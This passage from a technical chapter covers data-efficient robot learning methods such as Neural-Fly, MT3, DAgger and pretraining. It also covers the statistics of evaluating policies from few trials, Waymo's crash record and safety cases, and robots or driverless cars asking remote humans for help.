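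The training data came from a drone that flew random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second, giving 36,000 measurements from 12 minutes of flight. Because a drone tilts into the wind, a network could use the tilt as a shortcut to recognise each training wind. To discourage this, a second network predicted the wind from the first network's features, and training penalised features that made the prediction easy.

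In flight, the software compares the predicted force with the measured one and the drone's position with the planned path, then uses both differences to correct the coefficients. The calculation took 10 milliseconds on a small onboard computer, which ran it 50 times a second. The table gives the drone's average distance, in centimetres, from a figure-of-eight path.

| Wind | Standard controller | Adaptation without learned features | Features learned on another drone | Neural-Fly |
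|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 m/s | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 m/s | 14.7 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 m/s | 21.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| 8.5 m/s, varying by 2.4 | 28.2 | 12.1 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

The learned features still helped in winds stronger than any in training, and even when they were learned on a drone about half as heavy. At 8.5 metres per second, Neural-Fly's error was 23% lower than that of the best controller without learned features (5.3 compared with 6.9 centimetres). At 12.1 metres per second, twice the strongest training wind, it was only 14% lower (8.7 compared with 10.1 centimetres for a controller not shown in the table). In outdoor flights with a gentle breeze and satellite positioning, the average error was 7.5 centimetres.

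O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks to within a limit that grows with measurement noise, how fast the wind changes, and any force that the features can't represent. The drone can't use this limit to detect a problem, because the size of that last force is unknown during flight. The controller also keeps a matrix much like a Kalman filter's covariance, but its formula ignores the measured force, so it doesn't grow when the predictions are bad. An engineer could instead set an alarm on the gap between predicted and measured force. If ice on a rotor produced forces that no combination of the 12 coefficients could match, the gap should stay large.

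### Reusing parts of recorded tasks

A robot can also divide a task into parts and learn only some of them. To plug something in, it first has to bring the plug to the socket, by any safe path, and then push it in with a precise movement. The robot can use geometry to plan the approach, so a person only has to demonstrate the precise movement. Di Palo and Johns (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation*, applied this idea to everyday tasks such as grasping, pouring and inserting objects.

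*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger system called MT3. It takes an image with depth, isolates the target object and uses the instruction to find all stored demonstrations of the same skill. It then retrieves the demonstration whose object is most similar in shape and position. It estimates how the new object is turned and shifted relative to the stored one, moves the hand to the matching starting point and replays the recorded movement. This method assumes that objects of similar shape need the same movement.

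In tests on four skills, MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than every alternative did with 50. The researchers then recorded one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks, which took 17 hours, or about a minute per task. The robot tried each task twice, with 5 to 20 other objects in the scene, and succeeded in 78.25% of the trials. On 100 further tasks with objects it had no demonstrations for, it succeeded in 68%.

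An evaluator also identified what caused the failures on the 1,000 tasks, which gives some evidence about both premises of the argument for abstraction. The robot isolated the wrong part of the image in 19.5% of failures, retrieved an unsuitable demonstration in 22.3% and misjudged the object's position or orientation in 23.9%. About two thirds of the failures happened before the replay began, mostly because the robot had measured or matched the scene badly. For example, it could overlook a kettle's small spout and approach the kettle from the wrong side.

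Other failures happened because shape and position were not enough to choose a movement that would work. Backpacks that look alike can differ in stiffness, so a movement that slides a book into one may not work with another. In 20.2% of failures, the robot held an object differently from the way it had in the demonstration, and the replayed movement did not correct the difference.

MT3 also can't blend two demonstrations when the right movement lies between them, and it can't detect or correct errors during the replay. Before the replay starts, a person can check the estimated alignment on a screen and stop the robot if the alignment looks wrong. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect a single network trained on whole tasks to outperform MT3 eventually with enough data, because the network's performance was still rising quickly at 50 demonstrations per task.

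### Broad pretraining and a little task data

During pretraining, the network learns which variables are useful. Developers first train it on many tasks, then fine-tune it by training it further on a small set of demonstrations of the new task. They assume that the new task depends on mostly the same variables as the earlier tasks.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) compares large behavior models, which are robot policies trained on many tasks, with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The large behavior models learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which included over 500 tasks recorded by the institute. Evaluators ran the policies in random order without knowing which one they were testing. Each policy had 50 trials for each real-world task and condition, and usually 200 in simulation.

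On five difficult simulated tasks that were not in the pretraining data, the pretrained model needed less than 30% of the task data to match a policy trained from scratch. On a real task, setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them. However, the single-task policy was a weak baseline because it never finished the task.

Pretraining helped more in unfamiliar conditions. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned model clearly outperformed the single-task policy on 3 in normal conditions and on 10 when the researchers changed them. The number of pretraining tasks also mattered more when task data were scarce. With 15% of the task data, each increase in pretraining data measurably improved performance.

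Fine-tuning sometimes made the robot worse. On a task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 33.5% of trials, well below both the single-task policy and the pretrained model without fine-tuning. In 89 of 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position. The researchers also found an error in how they had scaled the pretraining data, which may have affected some results.

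A successor study, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), examined which additional data help. The researchers trained 89 policies using about 4,000 hours of robot and human recordings and 50 million image-and-text examples, and ran 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. Image-and-text data and recordings of other robots improved performance in changed conditions and on new tasks, and combining the useful kinds of data produced cumulative gains. Converting movements into discrete codes as an extra training target gave no significant benefit.

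Training only on robot data weakened the model's understanding of images and language, and adding useful kinds of other data restored it. A developer who fine-tunes on a small robot dataset should therefore check that the model still follows instructions. A pretrained policy also doesn't indicate when a new task lies outside what it learned, so it needs a separate monitor like those described earlier.

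### Corrections in the states the robot reaches

Good demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so small mistakes can grow. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell addressed this with DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Developers train a policy on demonstrations and let it act. An expert then labels the situations it reached with the right actions, and the developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and retrain the policy.

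In the early rounds, the expert can control part of the run. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the rule as

acting policy = β × expert + (1 − β) × learned policy

If β starts at 1 and halves each round, the expert chooses all the actions in the first round, half in the second and a quarter in the third. The learner therefore encounters more of its own mistakes each round. A car that drifts towards the kerb in the second round gets examples of steering back.

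DAgger measures the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, which is one of the two conditions for the linear growth in losses described in the previous section. The other condition, quick recovery from mistakes, still depends on the task. The original tests used a racing game, with a human as the expert, and Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert.

DAgger needs an expert that can give the right action for any situation. This is easy for a planning program but hard for a person who has to judge steering angles from recorded images. Many later systems let a person take control when the robot is about to fail, which makes corrections easier to give. Some combine these corrections with reinforcement learning, so the robot can also improve on what people show it. HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop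 Reinforcement Learning* (2024), stores demonstrations and corrections together and learns from both.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) starts from 20 successful demonstrations of each task. The robot then practises on its own while a person corrects it with a hand controller. The researchers compared it with HIL-SERL and two other methods on five real tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. They measured how often the robot succeeded and how often a person had to intervene. Interventions matter because the 20 demonstrations understate the human effort if someone also has to supervise hours of practice.

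*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises such systems for learning each whole task by reinforcement, without separating its stages, and for not explicitly addressing changes in appearance. Corrections collected at one table cover the mistakes the robot makes at that table. The person also detects failures during training, and this protection ends when the person leaves. HitL, a system that *Semantics-to-Contact* describes, brings in human help when its policy is uncertain, but this works only if the uncertainty rises before the mistake.

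### Varied places instead of repeated demonstrations

Developers who don't know which variables matter can collect data in which everything varies except the behaviour they want a network to learn. If the table, lighting and bottle change but the pouring movement stays much the same, the network is less likely to depend on the table.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured the effect with over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 real trials. For pouring water and placing a computer mouse, the researchers collected data in up to 32 places, each with a different object, and tested the policies in new places with new objects. The shortfall from a perfect score followed an approximate power law:

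shortfall = *c* × (number of place-object pairs)^(−*b*)

where *c* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, which is 50 per pair each time.

The researchers then collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people did this in one afternoon, using hand-held grippers instead of a robot. In eight new places, the policies succeeded in 87.5% of trials for folding towels and 90% for unplugging a charger. The two original tasks had success rates of 85% and 92.5%.

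For placing a mouse, the fitted law predicts that raising the score from about 0.93 to 0.99 would require 1,191 pairs. At 50 demonstrations per pair, that is 59,550 demonstrations, up from 1,600. The researchers did not test this prediction, which extends a line fitted to only six points.

The good results also depended on pretraining. In the pouring task, the policy scored 0.90 when its vision network was pretrained on a large image collection and then fine-tuned, but only 0.03 when the same network was trained from scratch on the demonstrations. The robot learned which differences to ignore from the varied places, but it already had useful visual features.

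Dreczkowski and colleagues found that variety also helped a single network trained on whole tasks. It did about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. Variety helped MT3 less consistently. Having more objects gave it closer matches for new objects but lowered its success on the objects it had learned from, because it sometimes selected a demonstration with a better matching position but the wrong object.

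### Data needed and warnings given

The table compares the amounts of data in these tests. The tasks differed in difficulty, so the rows don't rank the methods.

| Method | Data for one new task | What has to hold | Warning if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in symmetry (*SAVLA*) | 4 or 5 demonstrations, for 57% success | Turning the scene turns the right action | Only with an added detector, as in Chang and colleagues |
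| Gaussian process | Enough measurements to cover the working range | Similar inputs need similar corrections | Yes for distant inputs, no for changed conditions |
| Neural-Fly | 12 minutes of flight, then none for a new wind | Winds differ only in the mix of learned effects | None built in, but the force error could provide one |
| Retrieval and replay (MT3) | 1 demonstration | Similar shapes need the same movement | A person can check the alignment before the replay |
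| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 15% to 30% of the usual data, after 1,700 hours of pretraining | The new task uses features from earlier tasks | None |
| Human corrections (*ReF-HIL*) | 20 demonstrations plus supervised practice | Practice includes the mistakes that matter | Only while a person watches |
| Varied places | 1,600 demonstrations, then none for a new place | New places resemble the varied training places | None |

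Only the Gaussian process produces a warning as part of its ordinary output, and it does not detect a change in the wind. MT3, the method that needs the least data for a new task, cannot detect an error during the movement. Using little data therefore makes a separate monitor more important, but it also leaves few examples for setting the monitor's threshold. A conformal threshold with a 10% error rate needs at least nine held-out examples, and a developer with one demonstration per task has none to hold out.

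Abstraction can also help with calibration if tasks share a part that the developer can calibrate once. MT3 estimates an object's position the same way for all 1,000 tasks, so a developer could measure the error of that estimate on many objects and set one threshold for all of them. But the resulting error rate would be an average over objects, and could greatly understate the error rate for a kettle whose spout the robot tends to overlook.

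## How much a few trials can prove

A developer who has few examples for training usually has few trials for testing too. After every attempt on a real robot, someone has to put the objects back and record the result. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 60 trials as typical. Even a robot that succeeds in all of so few trials can have a substantial failure rate.

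### What a success rate supports

Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 of 20 independent trials. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of this result is *p*²⁰. A robot with a true rate of 90% would achieve it 12% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out 90%. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

*p*²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861

The engineer can therefore claim a success rate of at least 86%, using a method that gives a false claim at most 5% of the time. For 300 successes in 300 trials, the lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/300), or about 99%. When no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

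When some trials fail, the bound is the true rate at which a result at least this good would have a 5% chance of occurring. Here are the bounds for an observed success rate of 90%.

| Result | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 18 of 20 | 72% |
| 45 of 50 | 80% |
| 270 of 300 | 87% |

The crowd-navigation planner CoCoNav reached its goal in nine of ten trials, so its true success rate in that test could be as low as 61%.

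### Telling two policies apart

Comparing two policies takes more trials because chance affects both scores. Evaluators usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard normal distribution converts these levels to 1.96 and 0.84. For success rates of 80% and 90%, the number of trials for each policy is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

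or roughly 200. The squared gap is in the denominator, so telling 85% from 90% takes about 680 trials of each. With only 20 trials of each, the 80% policy would score at least as well as the 90% policy about a quarter of the time.

### Sequential tests

The formula requires a guess at the size of the gap, and a wrong guess can lead evaluators to run more trials than they need or too few to detect the difference. They can't just add trials until a difference appears, because each extra check of the results is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. When Snyder and colleagues applied a standard fixed-size test after every trial, it produced false differences more often than the intended 5%.

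Their own test, STEP, divides the permitted error among the looks at the data. The evaluator first sets a maximum number of trials. If this is 500, a 5% error rate allows 0.01 percentage points per look. A program then examines every possible pair of success counts at each stage. It marks as many as it can as grounds for stopping, while keeping the chance that two equally good policies reach a marked pair within the total error allowed up to that stage. During the experiment, the evaluator only has to look up whether the current pair is marked.

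In one comparison on a real robot, one version of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and another in 92%. STEP would have shown which was better after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum chosen beforehand. In another comparison, a robot put a carrot on a plate in 59% of trials when distracting objects were more common and 68% when they were rarer. The result was still undecided after 100 trials in each condition, and the researchers estimate that the evaluator would have to allow up to 500 if those were the true rates.

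STEP's reported saving of up to 32% is relative to earlier sequential tests, not to a fixed number of trials. Over three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for two older methods. Most of the advantage came from a very hard task with success rates of 0% and 3%. On each of the other two tasks, one of the older methods needed slightly fewer trials. STEP also records each trial only as a success or failure, so it can't give partial credit for a task that the robot nearly finished.

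### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

A simulator can supply thousands of trials, but its success rates may be too high or too low. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct this bias by running a small number of cases both ways:

estimate = average of all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the paired cases

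Suppose a policy scores 80% over all simulated runs. In the paired cases, it scores 78% in simulation and 70% in reality, so the estimate is 80 − 8 = 72%.

More simulated runs make the simulated average more precise, but not the correction. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the real scores, where ρ is the correlation within pairs. By this rough calculation, simulation helps only if ρ is above 0.5.

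In experiments by Badithela and colleagues, simulation replaced more real trials when simulated and real scores were more strongly correlated. They took a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on other objects. They paired real and simulated scores for 60 objects, averaging each score over five starting positions. The correlation was 0.72, and adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. This reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. When they tested that policy only from its three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

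The guarantee assumes that the extra simulated cases come from the same population as the real ones. The researchers took most of their simulated objects from a separate collection and removed types that had no real counterpart, so the assumption holds only approximately. A developer also can't know the correlation before running some pairs.

### Performance in new environments

The most direct way to learn how a policy performs in a new setting is to test it there. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup at an otherwise empty table. With other objects on the table, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gave a lower bound of 64% on its success rate, at 95% confidence. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the bound was 3.5%.

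Their bound refines the one above by adding a random fraction between 0 and 1 to the number of successes, which makes the confidence exactly 95% instead of at least 95%. No bound of this kind can be tighter, so it needs fewer trials for a given precision, and the benefit is largest in small samples.

PAC-Bayes bounds instead use the training environments themselves. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a robot that picks its policy at random from a probability distribution, which training adjusts. A standard version is

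*C* ≤ *Ĉ* + √[(KL(*P*‖*P*₀) + ln(2√*N* / δ)) / (2*N*)]

*C* is the expected failure rate in new environments, and *Ĉ* is the average failure rate in the *N* training environments. *P*₀ is the distribution over policies that the developer chose before seeing those environments, and *P* is the distribution after training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far *P* has moved from *P*₀. If *P*₀ gave equal weight to 148 policies and *P* put all its weight on one of them, the divergence would be ln 148, or about 5. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training environments.

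With *N* = 1,000, δ = 0.01, a training failure rate of 8% and a divergence of 5, the bound is

0.08 + √[(5 + 8.75) / 2,000] = 0.163

The policy should therefore succeed in at least 83.7% of new environments on average. If finding a policy that fits took a much harder search, and the divergence were 50, the guarantee would fall to about 75%. With 20 environments and a divergence of 5, it would be 38%.

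In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) trained robots by minimising a bound of this kind, which discouraged policies that fit the training examples too closely. They also used a tighter version that has no simple formula. In the first example, this version would give 86.7%. A test in 1,000 new environments with the same 8% failure rate would support about 90%, but the developer would have to find those environments.

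Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 simulated obstacle courses to obtain a guarantee that a small drone would avoid collisions in 88.6% of new courses. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result is consistent with the guarantee but only weakly confirms it, since 18 successes in 20 trials support a success rate of only 72% on their own. The basic guarantee also requires new courses to come from the same distribution as the training courses, so it doesn't cover differences between the simulator and the real drone.

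### Miles, injuries and deaths

On the road, each mile is a trial and the failures that matter most are extremely rare. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the perfect-record calculation to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The number of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 autonomous cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years without a death, or about 275 million miles, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million injury-free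 miles would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until many of the cars are on the road.

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2026). By the end of June, the total was 271.3 million, across Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are derived from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

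| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance can't plausibly explain these differences, but the human figures could be wrong. Police reports miss many injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The comparison accounts for where the cars drive but not the time of day. The injury reduction would disappear only if the true human rate were less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate, and neither problem seems likely to cause an error that large. The reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes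 fell by only 48%.

The company does its own analysis, but it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals and offers the data for download. In June 2025 it narrowed the public page to the outcomes in the table, saying that these measure safety most directly (Waymo, 2025). The downloads still include figures for minor collisions.

Waymo's record is still too short to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets. Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful test and reports deaths only together with serious injuries. The fall in serious crashes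 suggests that deaths have fallen too, unless the software's rare failures are unusually severe.

### When the trials differ from the conditions of use

All these calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which the system will work. Suppose 30% of the kitchens where the ice-pouring robot works have a second red object on the table. Its overall success rate would then be about 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 8% = 56%, which is below the 64% bound. That bound comes from trials without a second red object and is correct only for those conditions.

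People are bad at guessing which changes matter. In simulation, Vincent and colleagues changed the colours of objects or surroundings in five tasks. The success rate fell sharply in two tasks and hardly changed in the other three. They also warn against less obvious mistakes, such as testing while the sun goes down or running trials until enough have gone well.

Waymo's mileage represents only the places it has served. Its comparison leaves out freeways, and its five areas get little snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. In April 2026, a flood swept away an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, which is not one of the five areas. Even in one of those areas, the table would have counted the event only if someone had been hurt or an airbag had deployed.

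The software also changes as the miles accumulate. Waymo combines the miles of all its releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each comparison. The combined record measures how the service has performed so far, but not how the next version will perform. Suppose earlier versions drove 250 million miles without a death, and a new one is three times as deadly as human drivers. The new version would still have a 44% chance of completing its first 25 million miles without a death, which would bring the combined record to 275 million miles without one.

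Testing each version separately works for common outcomes. Between March and June 2026, the fleet drove about 17 million miles a month. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo, at its average rate, about 11, so a month is enough to show a difference. But human drivers would have only 3.6 serious crashes over the same distance. A first month with no serious crashes would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that a version has a lower rate than human drivers, and a single one would make the result inconclusive.

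### Safety cases

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need evidence besides test driving. One common answer is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Waymo says it divides the possible hazards into categories, sets acceptance criteria and checks each new release against them before the cars use it. It treats the crash statistics as a later check on this process. Its evidence includes simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

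A safety case can replace one untestable claim with several that engineers can test. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles, and the car fails to avoid the child at most once in 1,000 such encounters. Together, these rates imply at most one such collision per 100 million miles. Ordinary driving records can supply the encounter rate, and about 3,000 staged encounters without a failure would support the failure rate with 95% confidence.

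This works only if the staged encounters resemble real ones and the list of hazards is complete. Simulating crashes that humans have had won't complete the list, because it can't reveal the kinds of crash that only the software would cause.

Critics also doubt that the people who write safety cases look hard enough for such gaps. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that someone who has to show that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence, and should instead look for ways it could be unsafe. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who wrote it had treated the work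 as paperwork, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway.

Developers can reduce this problem by stating in advance what would count against their argument. In the example of the child and the van, 17 million miles of driving a month would produce about 170 encounters. If the car failed only once in 1,000 encounters, the chance of two or more failures in a month would be about 1%, so the developer could commit to withdrawing the claim if that happened.

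## Asking a remote human for help

Testing can measure how often a system makes mistakes, but it can't prevent the next one. When a system is uncertain about its answer, it can ask a person if there is time to wait for a reply.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the system's own choice is wrong, and *q* the probability that the person's answer is wrong. Let *E* be the cost of an error and *C* the cost of a question, including the wait. The expected costs are

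acting alone: *p* × *E*

asking: *q* × *E* + *C*

The system should therefore ask when

*p* > *q* + *C* / *E*

Suppose a driverless car reaches a street half closed by traffic cones and isn't sure which side to pass on. A wrong choice would get it stuck and cause 100 minutes of delay in total, counting the traffic behind it. Asking a remote human takes half a minute, and the answer is wrong 2% of the time. The car should ask if its own choice has more than a 0.02 + 0.5/100 = 2.5% chance of being wrong. Asking causes an average delay of 2.5 minutes, while acting alone causes an average of 10 minutes if the chance of error is 10%, but only 1 minute if it is 1%.

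The threshold is never lower than the person's error rate, so a system that is wrong less often than the person should not ask, even if *C* were zero. When an error would be disastrous, *C* / *E* is close to zero and the rule reduces to relying on whichever is less likely to be wrong, the system or the person.

The rule requires a calibrated *p*. A network that reports a 1% chance of error when the true figure is 10% would never ask about the cones. The developer also has to measure *q* on the cases the system asks about, which are harder than average. Someone who is right about 98% of ordinary street scenes may be right about only 80% of these harder ones, which would raise the threshold to 20.5%.

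How much the person can help depends on why the system is unsure. If it can't identify a kangaroo because its training data contained none, almost anyone watching the video can tell it what the animal is. If the image is blurred, the person sees the same blurred image and can't help much. If the system can't tell which of two cups its user wants, only the user can answer.

The system also has to be able to wait for an answer. The car at dusk had only about 1.4 seconds to spare, so an answer that took five seconds would have come too late. Asking for help suits a car that has stopped or can stop safely, or a robot standing at a table.

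Software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, can apply the same rule. An agent told to delete old customer records can usually stop and ask which ones count as old without endangering anyone. The main drawback is that the question takes the user's attention, so it is worth asking before a permanent deletion but not before a change the user can undo with one click.

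### KnowNo: pruning a list of options

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo for robots that plan with a large language model. In their main example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one of them is metal. The robot decides whether to ask in four steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene, the instruction and some examples from other scenes, and proposes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
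2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, which gives a probability for each of the five letters.
3. Conformal prediction removes every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person picks the right one or stops the robot if it isn't among them.

Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 55%, the metal bowl 30% and the other options 15% in total. With a threshold of 20%, both bowls remain and the robot asks which one to use. If the instruction named the plastic bowl and the model gave it 90%, the robot would go ahead without asking. The multiple-choice format matters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, so a longer description would make a plan look less likely.

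The conformal procedure described earlier sets the threshold using 400 examples in which people marked the right option. Labelling them took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer tasks. To be 99% certain that this calibration set would deliver the promised success rate, Ren and colleagues had to aim for a higher rate. By a rough calculation, promising 75% with 400 examples means aiming for about 80%.

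KnowNo's user chooses a success rate, and the calculation ignores both the burden of a question and the helper's error rate. The method suits a user who can say "no more than 15% failures" but can't quantify the burden of an interruption. However, the robot may ask for help even when the helper is no more likely than the robot to be right.

### Calibrating the whole task

Errors add up over the steps of a task. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration example, much like the whole-trajectory scores for pedestrians described earlier. The score is the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. If those probabilities were 80%, 35% and 60%, the score is 35%, and any threshold up to 35% would have kept the right option throughout. Conformal prediction then sets a threshold that keeps the right option at every step in the required share of tasks, and the robot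 applies this threshold at each step.

This works even though the robot's actions affect later steps. In the calibration tasks, all earlier actions are assumed to be right, and in a new task they are right until the robot makes its first mistake. The task then counts as a failure, so later steps can't increase the number of failed tasks.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items to suit a person's tastes, only some of which the robot knew. The target success rate was 75%. The table compares KnowNo with a robot that never asks for help and with a simpler rule that adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches a set level.

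| | KnowNo | Simpler rule | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Completed tasks | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Steps at which the robot asked | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Trials in which the robot asked at least once | 92% | 100% | 0% |

The researchers tuned the simpler rule to give as many correct plans as KnowNo in simulation. The rule would have asked for help at 87% of steps if it had been set to 75% without this tuning. Help nearly doubled the success rate, but the robot needed it in 46 of 50 trials. The 37 completed tasks are consistent with the target, but 50 trials are only enough by themselves to support a success rate of at least about 62%.

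In a second test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen had a target of 85% correct plans. Its plans were correct in 87% of trials, but it completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution. It asked for help in 67% of trials. With GPT-3.5 as its language model, which favoured some answer letters over others, the plans still met the target, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases. A robot with a worse model therefore asks for help more often rather than failing more often, as long as someone is there to answer.

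### When the helper is wrong

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. Without that assumption, a one-step plan can fail in two ways. Pruning may have removed the right option, which happens in at most a share ε of cases, or the robot may have asked and received a wrong answer. If the robot asks in a share *h* of cases,

failure rate ≤ ε + *h* × *q*

In the kitchen test, ε was 15% and *h* was 67%. If the person had answered wrongly 5% of the time, the limit on wrong plans would have risen from 15% to about 18.4%. For longer tasks, *h* becomes the average number of questions per task. A three-step task with questions at 58% of steps has 1.74 questions on average, so the same 5% error rate would raise the limit by 8.7 points, from 25% to 33.7%.

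A lower target for ε can make this problem worse. The robot prunes fewer options, asks for help more often and gives the person more chances to be wrong. If it asked every time, *h* × *q* would equal *q*, and no threshold could guarantee a failure rate below the person's own.

Ren and colleagues name faithful help as a limitation and suggest adding a model of human error. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the approach to teams of robots. A single planner for the whole team would face too many combinations, since four robots with 10 possible actions each have 10,000 joint choices. The robots therefore choose one after another, each with its own prediction set, so an operator can see which robot is unsure. The team first tries choosing in a different order and asks the operator only after a set number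 of attempts. The algorithm then uses the operator's decision as given, so a wrong answer would weaken this method's guarantee in the same way.

A developer could include the person in the calibration by recording what real helpers answer under working conditions, rather than the right answers, and counting a task as a success only if the robot and helper together got it right. This would measure *h* × *q* directly, but the result would apply only to helpers with similar training, screens and workload.

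### How driverless cars use remote assistance

Remote assistance is advice from a distant person to a driverless vehicle that keeps driving itself. It differs from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes over a network connection. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), when one of the company's cars sends a request, an available agent responds, and the car decides whether to use the advice. Agents don't watch particular cars. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

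The questions range from whether a passenger has left the car clean to how to get around an obstacle. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the practice, in a letter that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's thinking time, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers. A car can therefore ask early, keep collecting evidence, and drop the question if a better view answers it. This makes asking less burdensome, so cars should ask more often than the simple rule would suggest.

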